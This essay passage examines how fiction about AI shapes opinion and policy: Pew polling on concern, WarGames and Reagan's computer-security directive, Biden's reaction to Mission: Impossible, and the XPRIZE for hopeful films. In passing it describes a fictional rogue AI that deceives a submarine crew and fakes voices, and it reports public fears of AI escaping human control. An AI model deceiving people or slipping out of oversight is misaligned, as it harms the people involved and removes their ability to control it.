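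These participants also thought of hopeful fiction more easily than the Budapest students did. They mentioned James Bond's gadgets, the flip phones in *Star Trek* and the tiny robots that repaired its android. They tended to treat the benefits in these stories as realistic and the dangers as laughable. Science fiction in general therefore does not seem to produce the imagination gap, which may be specific to AI or to people who grew up more recently.

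Kitzinger's *Questioning the sci-fi alibi* (2010) examined how scientists and policymakers blame fiction for public resistance. She found little strong evidence for many of their claims and argued that the accusation often serves to dismiss people's concerns as irrational. McNeal's attack on the campaign against killer robots is an example.

### When a danger sounds like a film

A few of the Budapest students thought the films were so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI in reaction, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest, but did not test, that people may take a real danger less seriously because it resembles a science fiction plot. An earlier set of interviews with experts contains what looks like an example.

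*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars who studied AI or its future. The film they mentioned most often was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001*. Almost all of those asked about superintelligence said it belonged in fiction. One scientist said that warnings about jobs and human survival were "completely untrue, broadly" and very annoying to people in the field.

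Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. It describes AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. The scholars of 2020 also had a technical argument for dismissing this danger, since the systems of the time could do only narrow tasks. But its resemblance to *The Terminator* probably made it easier for them to dismiss, and perhaps also for the students who placed it a century or two in the future.

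The scholars thought the familiar stories portrayed AI as either a threat or a solution to everything. They saw a lack of stories about AI's ordinary work in factories, farms and postal sorting. One spoke of a "story crisis", and another wondered how people would feel if their earliest AI story had been *WALL-E* rather than one about HAL or Skynet. These are experts' impressions of what the public hears, and Chubb and colleagues did not check them with the public.

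Vicsek and Pinter think people need detailed visions of a better society, a more ambitious goal than accurate stories about postal sorting. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Others have offered prizes for hopeful stories. The argument is that people who cannot describe a good future will only react to harms. This is plausible, but the interviews show only that the students lacked such a vision. Nobody compared their political views or actions with those of people who had one.

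### Students who had used ChatGPT

In the interviews of 2021–22, many students had no experience of advanced AI. Several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. Their ideas about AI often came mainly from science fiction. By 2024–25, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. The earlier students had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever. Hardly anyone assumed this three years later, and some worried that AI was already taking over creative work.

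Some students found the films more believable after using a chatbot that could already converse fluently, while others felt it showed how exaggerated the films were. The two rounds involved different groups of 30 people, so some of the change could come from who took part. News coverage of AI had also grown, which makes it hard to attribute the change to personal experience alone.

Concern about AI has risen in the United States even as millions of people have taken up chatbots. Robert Lee's 1963 survey had suggested that people who worked with computers felt almost no unease about them. If familiarity had the same effect today, concern should have fallen as chatbot use spread.

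### American concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center asks Americans every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. The overall figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), and the figures by age group come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

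| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise came between mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old, and early August 2023. The overall figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that cannot explain a rise that came later.

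Old films are a poor explanation for a sudden rise in unease about AI. *The Terminator* was 38 years old in 2022, and the share of AI characters who are villains had barely changed in decades. Their steady influence may explain why people were already uneasy, but something else must have changed in 2023.

New films don't explain the changes in concern any better. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is a rogue AI, opened in American cinemas less than three weeks before Pew's 2023 survey, and its sequel, *The Final Reckoning*, opened less than three weeks before the 2025 survey. Compared with the previous survey, concern was 14 points higher in 2023 and one point lower in 2025.

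Product releases fit the dates better. ChatGPT spread during those eight months, and OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. But in the same month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and in May leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered all of this, so the timing cannot distinguish people who disliked the chatbot from people alarmed by the warnings.

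AI use kept growing after 2023, and by 2026 roughly one American in four used a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Overall concern hardly changed, so the simple theory that using AI makes people worry doesn't explain these years either.

### Young people and jobs

Although the overall figure stayed flat, concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that young people have seen more dystopian stories than their elders. If such stories were the main cause of concern, young Americans should have been among the most concerned in 2021, but they were the least. Older people may be warier of new technology, which could hide some effect of films, but it would not explain why the young caught up so quickly.

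Fear for jobs better explains the trend among the young. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) also found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs, and that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it.

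Workers have also become more worried about their own jobs. In a Gallup poll reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

Job fears do not fully explain concern about AI. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% between 2024 and 2026, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points. People close to retirement may expect AI to destroy jobs without feeling threatened by it.

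### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction, a scenario that resembles the plot of many films, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk.

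Several polls that month found public concern about AI. In a survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

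The 64% was close to earlier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave the same answer in February, before the resignation, and YouGov (2026) reports 71% in early May. The comparison with Pew is rough because 16% of its respondents said they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion in February, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with about 65% in AP-NORC's poll. The pollsters used different questions and panels, so this difference does not show that people had become less concerned, but there is no sign of a September jump in this opinion.

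Coxon may have made the danger seem more serious to people who already thought AI was moving too fast. To measure this, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and after the resignation.

The gap between the parties is easier to see. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. Part of the difference between the polls may again come from the pollsters' methods, but Fortune reported that President Donald Trump had opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. Films seem a less likely cause, since Republicans and Democrats have presumably seen much the same ones.

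Fear that AI could cause human extinction is widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, although they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. In the University of Delaware's survey of March 2020, long before ChatGPT, more than half of respondents worried that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Films are a more likely source of that earlier fear than any product, since no product then was remotely like Skynet. But Stephen Hawking and other well-known people had also been warning about AI for years, and the polls cannot show whether films or these warnings influenced respondents.

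### What the dates leave open

Repeated polls can date a change in opinion, sometimes to within a few months, which rules out causes that came later or had been constant for years. They cannot separate causes that arrived together or show whether one cause depended on another. Americans might have greeted ChatGPT with more excitement if they had not seen forty years of films about what a talking computer could turn into. In that case, films would be partly responsible for the rise in 2023, even though none of them caused it alone.

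Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story about the September poll, worried most about losing his job. He described self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, then brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody". "People relate to that," he added. A pollster could count him as afraid of unemployment or as influenced by Hollywood. Knowing when he became worried might help to settle which came first, but the annual polls record how people feel, not why or since when.

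## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and two American presidents

Presidents' opinions are easier to trace than the public's, because archivists keep presidents' diaries and drafts, and aides talk to reporters. Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden each watched a thriller about a dangerous computer at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and later signed an order on a related subject. These are the best-known examples of fiction influencing policy through officials rather than through public opinion. The evidence of influence is much better for Reagan than for Biden.

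### A schoolboy who telephones the missiles

In *WarGames* (1983), the US Air Force tests its missile crews with a launch order they think is real, and too many of them refuse to fire. Engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, replace the crews with a computer called WOPR, which constantly plays simulated wars and learns from them. David Lightman, a Seattle student, has his computer dial every telephone number in a Californian town, hoping to find a games company. He reaches WOPR instead and picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's staff mistake the simulated Soviet attack for a real one. WOPR also can't tell the simulation from reality, and it starts working out the launch codes to win. It gives up only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner.

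The film therefore shows the danger of a government giving a machine control of its missiles, as in *Colossus*, and the danger of a stranger getting into that machine by telephone.

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes did research for their *WarGames* script. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls having a drink with General James Hartinger of NORAD, who loved the film's message that humans should stay in the loop. Hartinger complained that the Pentagon was always trying to take humans out of the loop to save time.

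The writers consulted Willis Ware about the break-in. He was a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank near Lasker's home. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes an April 1967 paper in which Ware warned that once people could reach a computer from outside, anyone with the right skills could break in and roam around. Few people in government had listened. Ware had also helped design NORAD's software, and told the writers that their plot was plausible because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open.

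### Reagan's question

Lasker arranged the screening. The Reagans had often been guests at his parents' dinner parties, and shortly before the film's release he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway and rang her office. *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan saw it at Camp David the following day, according to the Reagan Library's list of the president's films and the White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983).

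Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, told MEL that the audience was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether that could really happen. The president's doctor said it could and that he had done it, referring to the scene in which David uses the ring pull of a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone.

On 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. According to Kaplan, who drew on interviews and documents in the Reagan Library, the president put down his index cards, described the plot at length, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

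Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked as an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and reasoned that other countries could do the same to America. He was also an old friend of Ware's.

Reagan's question could have meant more than one thing. Weinberg remembers the film as being about a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear war, and a president preparing for arms talks may well have seen it the same way. Latham answered Reagan's question as one about break-ins, the subject he knew. Neither Kaplan nor Weinberg describes anyone investigating whether a computer might start a war on its own. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes that the government put more humans in the loop after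 Reagan saw the film, but he offers no evidence. As far as the record goes, only the portrayal of hacking in *WarGames* influenced policy.

### What NSDD-145 ordered

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins by arguing that telephone networks and computers were merging and that foreign governments were already exploiting both. It does not mention *WarGames*.

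Reagan ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, and to protect other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat. He set up a steering group of senior officials, chaired by the national security adviser, and a committee under it to write detailed policy. He made the secretary of defence responsible for carrying out the policy and the director of the NSA its "national manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards.

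Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including business and personal ones. Its text is more limited, letting the NSA examine government systems and telling officials to encourage and advise private companies, and assist them where appropriate. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, still objected to giving the NSA a role in the lives of Americans, because its job was spying on foreigners. He sponsored a law that overrode the directive, and President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

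### The policy Reagan replaced

NSDD-145 also revised and replaced PD/NSC-24, Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. An early version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is in the CIA's files. According to its cover sheet, dated 7 September 1983, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's directive. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening, and worked from an NSA draft.

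The CIA official who filled in the sheet thought that adding computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy and that the NSA's new role was controversial. *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, a CIA document, lists the ways the draft went beyond Carter's version, such as giving the steering group power over budgets.

The official also wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with *National Security Decision Directive-97* (1983), on national security telecommunications, which the White House had issued without proper consultation. A CIA memo on that directive is dated 13 June 1983, nine days after Reagan saw the film. That is too soon for the film to have prompted the directive, so his staff must already have been working on related problems.

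The cover sheet doesn't give a reason for rewriting Carter's directive. Kaplan's account, in which the president's question set off a series of studies and memos, fits the dates and explains why a policy about telephones and radio was extended to computers. But the NSA had its own reasons to want a wider role, and computers were spreading through government regardless of the film. The film probably made the work happen sooner and gave it the president's backing. Without it, the government would probably still have had a computer security policy within a few years, perhaps one that gave the NSA less power.

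Kaplan's story seems to be sound, because he names the people involved and White House records support the date of the screening. He did have a reason to tell a striking story about a president startled by a teen film, since his book on the history of cyber war was coming out a few days after his article. But the story did not begin as publicity for the film, because Parkes learnt of its influence on policy only when Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*.

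Weinberg, who has written a book about the Reagans' film nights, says that Reagan watched films for entertainment and denies that they influenced his policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. A loyal aide might be expected to say so, and in any case his denial doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computer security.

### Clips in a committee room

Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL that members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* at important committee hearings on computer crime, and that legislators described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. In October 1984, Congress passed the first federal law against hacking, which made it a felony to access classified information on a computer without authorisation. A broader act followed in 1986 and is still the main federal law on the subject.

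Congress was considering computer crime legislation before *WarGames* opened. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) is the transcript of a hearing on one such bill, held on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film's release. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports six computer crime bills introduced in the House during 1983 and several days of hearings on hackers.

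Real hackers were in the news by then. On 26 September 1983, a House subcommittee heard from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a Milwaukee group that had broken into computers around the country. BRG's *Nervous System* notes that he was a fan of *WarGames*. He gave reporters that summer a real-life example of the film's story, and it is difficult to say how much of the attention was due to Hollywood and how much to Patrick.

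The subcommittee's report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), concluded that the media concentrated on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from staff with authorised access. It recommended stronger clearance procedures for federal workers, more research and a national commission. It also criticised the lack of federal leadership, five months before Reagan signed NSDD-145. GAO, Congress's auditor, told members in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive agreed with the main thrust of these recommendations. This is further evidence that Washington was already heading towards such a policy.

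*WarGames* may have helped the bills along by showing members what a break-in looked like, though it did not put computer crime on the agenda. Few members would have used a modem. Dorfling's viewers similarly used films to picture ideas they had picked up elsewhere. The risk is that people who rely on films in this way will picture the threats that look good on screen and overlook others, such as a dishonest clerk with a valid password.

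### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is the Entity, an AI that nobody controls. At the start, it tricks the crew of a Russian submarine into firing at an enemy that isn't there, and their own torpedo comes back and sinks them. It then gets into the computers of banks, armies and intelligence agencies. Governments want to capture and use it, while Tom Cruise's character wants to destroy it. It can erase a man from live camera footage, and in one scene it imitates a colleague's voice over the hero's earpiece to send him the wrong way.

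The link between the *Mission: Impossible* film and government policy comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him at Camp David. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story, quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The story dates the screening only to "one weekend".

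Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government, under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write safety standards, and the Commerce Department was to produce guidance on labelling and watermarking AI-generated material. Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. Agencies had between 90 and 365 days to finish their tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

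Most of the Associated Press story covers events before and around the screening. Biden's cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had his science advisers. Biden had questioned technology executives, and in June, a month before the film opened, he met civil society groups in San Francisco. Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien attribute the president's interest in labels and watermarks to these fake images and sounds.

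The order also built on voluntary promises from AI companies, which the White House announced on 21 July, nine days after the film's American release. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing for action, the European Union was finishing its own AI law, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. The order would therefore almost certainly have existed without the film, probably in much the same form, and nobody has pointed to a clause that the film inspired.

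The film may still have affected how Biden felt about the work. On 26 October, he kept his aides in the Oval Office for 70 minutes to go through the order, though the meeting was planned for 30. This shows that he cared about the subject, but hearing his own voice faked would also have given him good reason to care.

### How Reed's remark grew

Reed's sentence implies that Biden was already worried. Later reports gave the film a larger role. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on Military.com, called his latest push on AI "in part inspired" by the film and attributed this to a White House official, although Reed had not quite said it. The headline of The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* suggests that his worry began with the film, but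 the article mentions his earlier meetings.

All of this happened within days, and the exaggeration seems to owe more to the story's appeal than to dishonesty. A president frightened by a Tom Cruise film is more entertaining to read about than a list of tasks for the Commerce Department. People who come across the story now, long after the order stopped being in force, are likely to read the exaggerated version.

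Reed also had a reason to tell the story. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes how he led the work on the order, and says that he and Biden believed large technology companies had become arrogant. An anecdote about the president's film night makes a long order easier to explain, and makes the president seem to share ordinary people's fears. This doesn't mean that Reed invented it, but he is the only witness whose account has been widely reported, whereas the Reagan story has several witnesses and is supported by government papers.

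Reed's account also doesn't mention Biden asking a question like the one Reagan put to Vessey, which officials then investigated and answered. No one has reported that Biden asked whether an AI could sink a submarine.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

Official texts sometimes refer to fiction openly. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law on robots. Parliament's summary gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which a committee prepared for the vote, opens by citing Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion's living statue, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as proof that people have long dreamt of building intelligent machines.

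Lawyers commented on the resolution's references to fiction. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) joked that it was unclear whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators. JD Supra linked the Parliament's interest in ethics to Asimov's laws, which the resolution also discusses. The resolution treats the laws as directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws cannot be turned into computer code. This sensibly corrects the stories, in which the robots themselves have to obey the laws.

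The resolution's proposals do not appear to depend on any of these stories. The Parliament wanted the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, and rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. Its most controversial idea was that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" in law. This resembles Data's hearing, but the purpose was to make sure that victims got compensation. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, partly because they thought science fiction had distorted how its supporters saw robots. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not include this status.

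Counting references like these in official documents would be a misleading way to measure fiction's influence on governments in the cases here. The European resolution would count as heavily influenced, although removing its fictional references would not have changed its requests. The count would also miss the influence on NSDD-145, which a film probably helped to bring about. Even the references it did find could mislead, because Hughes and Kitzinger found that people in their focus groups who said "Frankenstein" were often not talking about the story.

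### Fiction on purpose

Some officials now ask for science fiction. Bankston, in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, reports that the US Marines use it to imagine future wars and that the Army Cyber Institute presents possible threats as graphic novels. Military academies teach *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 thriller about a war with China. Its co-author Peter W. Singer co-hosted the podcast on which Parkes talked about *WarGames*. People who tell the story of Reagan and the film often believe that fiction is useful to governments, so they may be inclined to give the film the credit.

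Scientists have tried to use films in a similar way. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film consultants, calls this the "WarGames effect". He told MEL that many consultants hope to frighten the public into supporting a cause, much as the campaigners against autonomous weapons hoped the term "killer robots" would interest journalists. The advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, 1998 films about objects from space on course to hit Earth, wanted people to stop giggling at the danger. Kirby says the danger is now taken more seriously, and that this change even led to public hearings.

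Ware does not seem to have had such a plan. Lasker called RAND's public affairs office because he needed help with a script, and the office put him in touch with Ware, who had been warning about the problem since 1967.

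## The Future Vision XPRIZE and the push for hopeful films

The scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* hoped that a frightening film would make people take a danger seriously. Technology companies and foundations now pay for stories meant to reassure people, in which AI and other inventions turn out well. The largest effort so far is the Future Vision XPRIZE of 2026, a $3.5 million film competition. Many of its backers sell AI or invest in it, but an organisation that warns about AI funded hopeful stories several years earlier.

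### From a worldbuilding contest to a film fund

Staff at the Future of Life Institute kept finding images of the Terminator beside articles about their work. The institute's worldbuilding contest asked teams from different fields to imagine futures with friendly AI. Scientific American describes several of these futures, including one in which a central AI shares out goods fairly and another in which people belong to digital nations without territory. The institute also supported the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts, first held in 2022. In the winning script, a rare murder shakes residents' faith in their town, where AI serves everyone equally.

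The institute would not gain sales if people felt better about AI, and it published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The institute's Emilia Javorsky argues that people have to imagine a risk before they can prevent it, and a good future before they can steer towards it, so she sees hopeful stories and warnings as serving the same purpose.

Google's interest is partly commercial. In 2024 it put marketing money into the horror film *Cuckoo* through 100 Zeros, its venture with the talent management and production company Range Media Partners. Newcombe's *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda* reports that the venture's logo appeared in the opening credits but that Google sought no publicity. In 2025 the two companies launched a programme to commission short films over 18 months, and Google says in *A short film program to explore AI on screen* that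 it hopes to turn some of them into features.

In the programme's first film, *Sweetwater*, Michael Keaton plays a man who visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother, a film star played by Kyra Sedgwick. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* presents the film as a way to start a conversation about "generative ghosts", digital copies of people who have died. The second commission, *Lucid*, is about a couple who risk everything on a device for sharing dreams.

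By October 2026, 100 Zeros aimed to influence how technology appears on screen, try out new forms of entertainment, and get to know actors and producers, according to Infobae's *Google ingresa en Hollywood con una misión* (2026). Its next productions are series of very short episodes for phones, due on Google's television app from December. In one, a reality show called *Dateable*, a woman who hopes to find love before she turns 30 films herself with an Android phone, which runs Google's software.

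Google also invested $75 million in the film studio A24 in June 2026 to develop AI tools for film-making (Knapp, 2026, *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership*). A24 had distributed *Ex Machina* in the United States. Although the deal did not concern how films portray AI, the announcement drew a negative response, and A24 had to reassure people that the work would not resemble the AI generation they disliked (Howard, 2026, *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well*).

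### A prize for hope

XPRIZE is a foundation that runs large-prize competitions. Its founder, Peter Diamandis, trained as an engineer and a doctor, and became known for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight. He grew up watching *Star Trek* and wanted a modern equivalent for young people. He took the idea to Rod Roddenberry, the son of the series' creator, who agreed to sponsor it. Google and Range joined through 100 Zeros.

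Entrants had from 9 March to 15 August 2026 to submit a film or trailer of up to three minutes and a written outline of up to twelve pages. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* asked for a "compelling, hopeful" vision of a future that technology makes possible. Kelley (2026), in *Future Vision XPRIZE*, a supporter's account, explains that the organisers wanted a future in which people face real trouble and find a way through, or at least believe they can, rather than a utopia without stakes.

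Film-makers could use live action, animation or AI, but Diamandis required the script to be written by a person. He told Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative* (2026) that the films should have "human spirit and purpose". In March he thought there might be 5,000 or even 10,000 entrants. The final count was more than 2,500, and the organisers chose fifty for the public to see and vote on.

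In August, XPRIZE (2026) named Roddenberry, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, and Mira Lane, a Google vice president, as judges. John Zissimos of Salesforce joined them as a fifth judge at the final on 25 September. Lane and Zissimos both worked for sponsors of the competition.

The judging and some of the videos also drew complaints. XPRIZE replied on its launch page that a partner had been managing the review, that it had removed videos inconsistent with its values from its YouTube playlist, and that it would take an active part in the last stages. It did not say what the removed videos showed.

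### The boy who rebuilt his mother

The winner was *The Gifted*, a trailer that one film-maker, working as Jeff Synthesized, made with AI. In it, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her diary and recordings of her voice. The AI he creates spreads through the town's networks. According to Google's description, cited in Newsroom America's *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), it quietly looks after everyone there.

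Synthesized received $100,000 to develop the screenplay and $2.5 million towards a feature film, which Range and Google will help to produce. Four runners-up received $100,000 each. Moonshots, the events company that held the final, calls the $2.5 million a grant, while *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) calls it an equity investment, which would normally give the investor a share of any profits. The organisers also plan to let the public buy a stake.

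Google's two best-known film projects, *Sweetwater* and *The Gifted*, both feature an AI copy of somebody's dead mother, an idea that some viewers will find comforting and others ghoulish. *The Gifted* is optimistic, but its premise is very close to that of "Be Right Back", a 2013 *Black Mirror* episode in which a widow orders a copy of her partner built from his messages and recordings. The copy is never quite him, and she ends up keeping it in the attic.

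The plot could also worry people concerned about AI safety. Nobody in the town seems to have agreed to let an AI into its networks, and everything depends on the AI being kind. In *Star Trek*, Data answers to a captain and receives a legal hearing. The boy's AI has neither in the published summaries, although a feature film will have time to address this.

### Do bleak stories hold technology back?

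The organisers have two arguments for paying for such films, the first of which is about public opinion. Diamandis blames *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror* for giving people a single, dreadful picture of the future. If that is all they can picture, he asked in an interview for *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), "why would you want to live there?" He told Observer that fear of AI was growing and would lead to serious social unrest.

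He overstates how bleak films are. He challenged Quiroz-Gutierrez to talk about one positive film about technology, and *Interstellar* and *The Wild Robot* both qualify. Stat Significant counted only about half of AI characters as villains. Vicsek and Pinter's imagination gap supports him better, although few of their students expected the bad futures to happen, and surveys have found only a weak link between viewing and fear.

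The other argument is that stories inspire inventors. Moonshots calls bleak futures an expensive failure of imagination, because engineers build things like submarines and video calls decades after they appear in stories. Kelley makes the same argument in almost the same words, so the two should not count as separate opinions. There are real cases, such as the Amazon Echo, whose engineers had the *Star Trek* computer in mind. However, a list of such successes leaves out harmful inventions and those that nobody built. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard had read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

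Scientific American raises a third possibility, that gloomy expectations change how AI behaves. In a study at the MIT Media Lab, people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off hostile exchanges in which it seemed to confirm their fears. The effect is plausible because chatbots respond to the tone of what people type. But the researchers created these expectations just before the conversation, and nobody has shown that a film seen years earlier has the same effect.

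### The objection that it is advertising

Newcombe's headline calls the 100 Zeros films propaganda. ETCentric's *Google Launches Initiative for Positive Film, TV Views on Tech* reports that Google expected some product placement, such as a character using an Android phone, but cared more about giving young people a good general impression of technology. Newcombe found that Lane's LinkedIn page described her work as helping to "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives". The prize's other backers included Salesforce, which sells AI to businesses, and the investors Cathie Wood and Ben Horowitz, whose firms own stakes in AI companies. Google recommended its own film-making tool, Flow, to entrants when it announced the competition.

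Google's entertainment executive Jonathan Zepp has replied that screen portrayals of technology are often somewhat misinformed, and that everyone benefits from an accurate account. Accuracy is a weak defence of *Sweetwater*, in which a hologram replaces a dead mother. The films themselves offer a better one. Google's 2025 call for ideas asked for the emotional and ethical dilemmas of living with intelligent machines, and the technology in *Sweetwater* gives the son both comfort and unresolved grief.

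Sponsorship may matter more for the stories it leaves out than for those it funds. Google can commission an ambivalent film about AI, but it seems unlikely to commission one in which Google is the villain. Infobae gives a stronger example of such influence in Amazon MGM's decision to shelve *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI. Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI, which gave it a motive to shelve the film but doesn't prove that this was the reason. Neon, which took up the film, had earlier released *Cuckoo* with Google's help.

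None of this applies in the same way to the Future of Life Institute, which has a cause to promote but would gain nothing from persuading people that AI is safe.

### Warnings, layoffs and executives

A campaign against bleak stories could also remove useful warnings. *WarGames* probably hastened an American policy on computer security by showing something going wrong. Kelley accepts that cautionary tales help people navigate risk, and argues only that people also need something to aim for. Diamandis goes further and treats the fear itself as the problem. If some of the dangers are real, a film that made people less afraid without making AI safer would leave them worse informed.

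People also have reasons to worry about AI that don't come from films. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the prize appeared soon after the payments company Block laid off 4,000 employees, a decision its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, linked to what AI tools could do. Diamandis argues that a hopeful example matters more as fear grows, which could be true whatever caused the fear. But a story about a grieving boy doesn't address how a truck driver who loses his job to AI would support himself.

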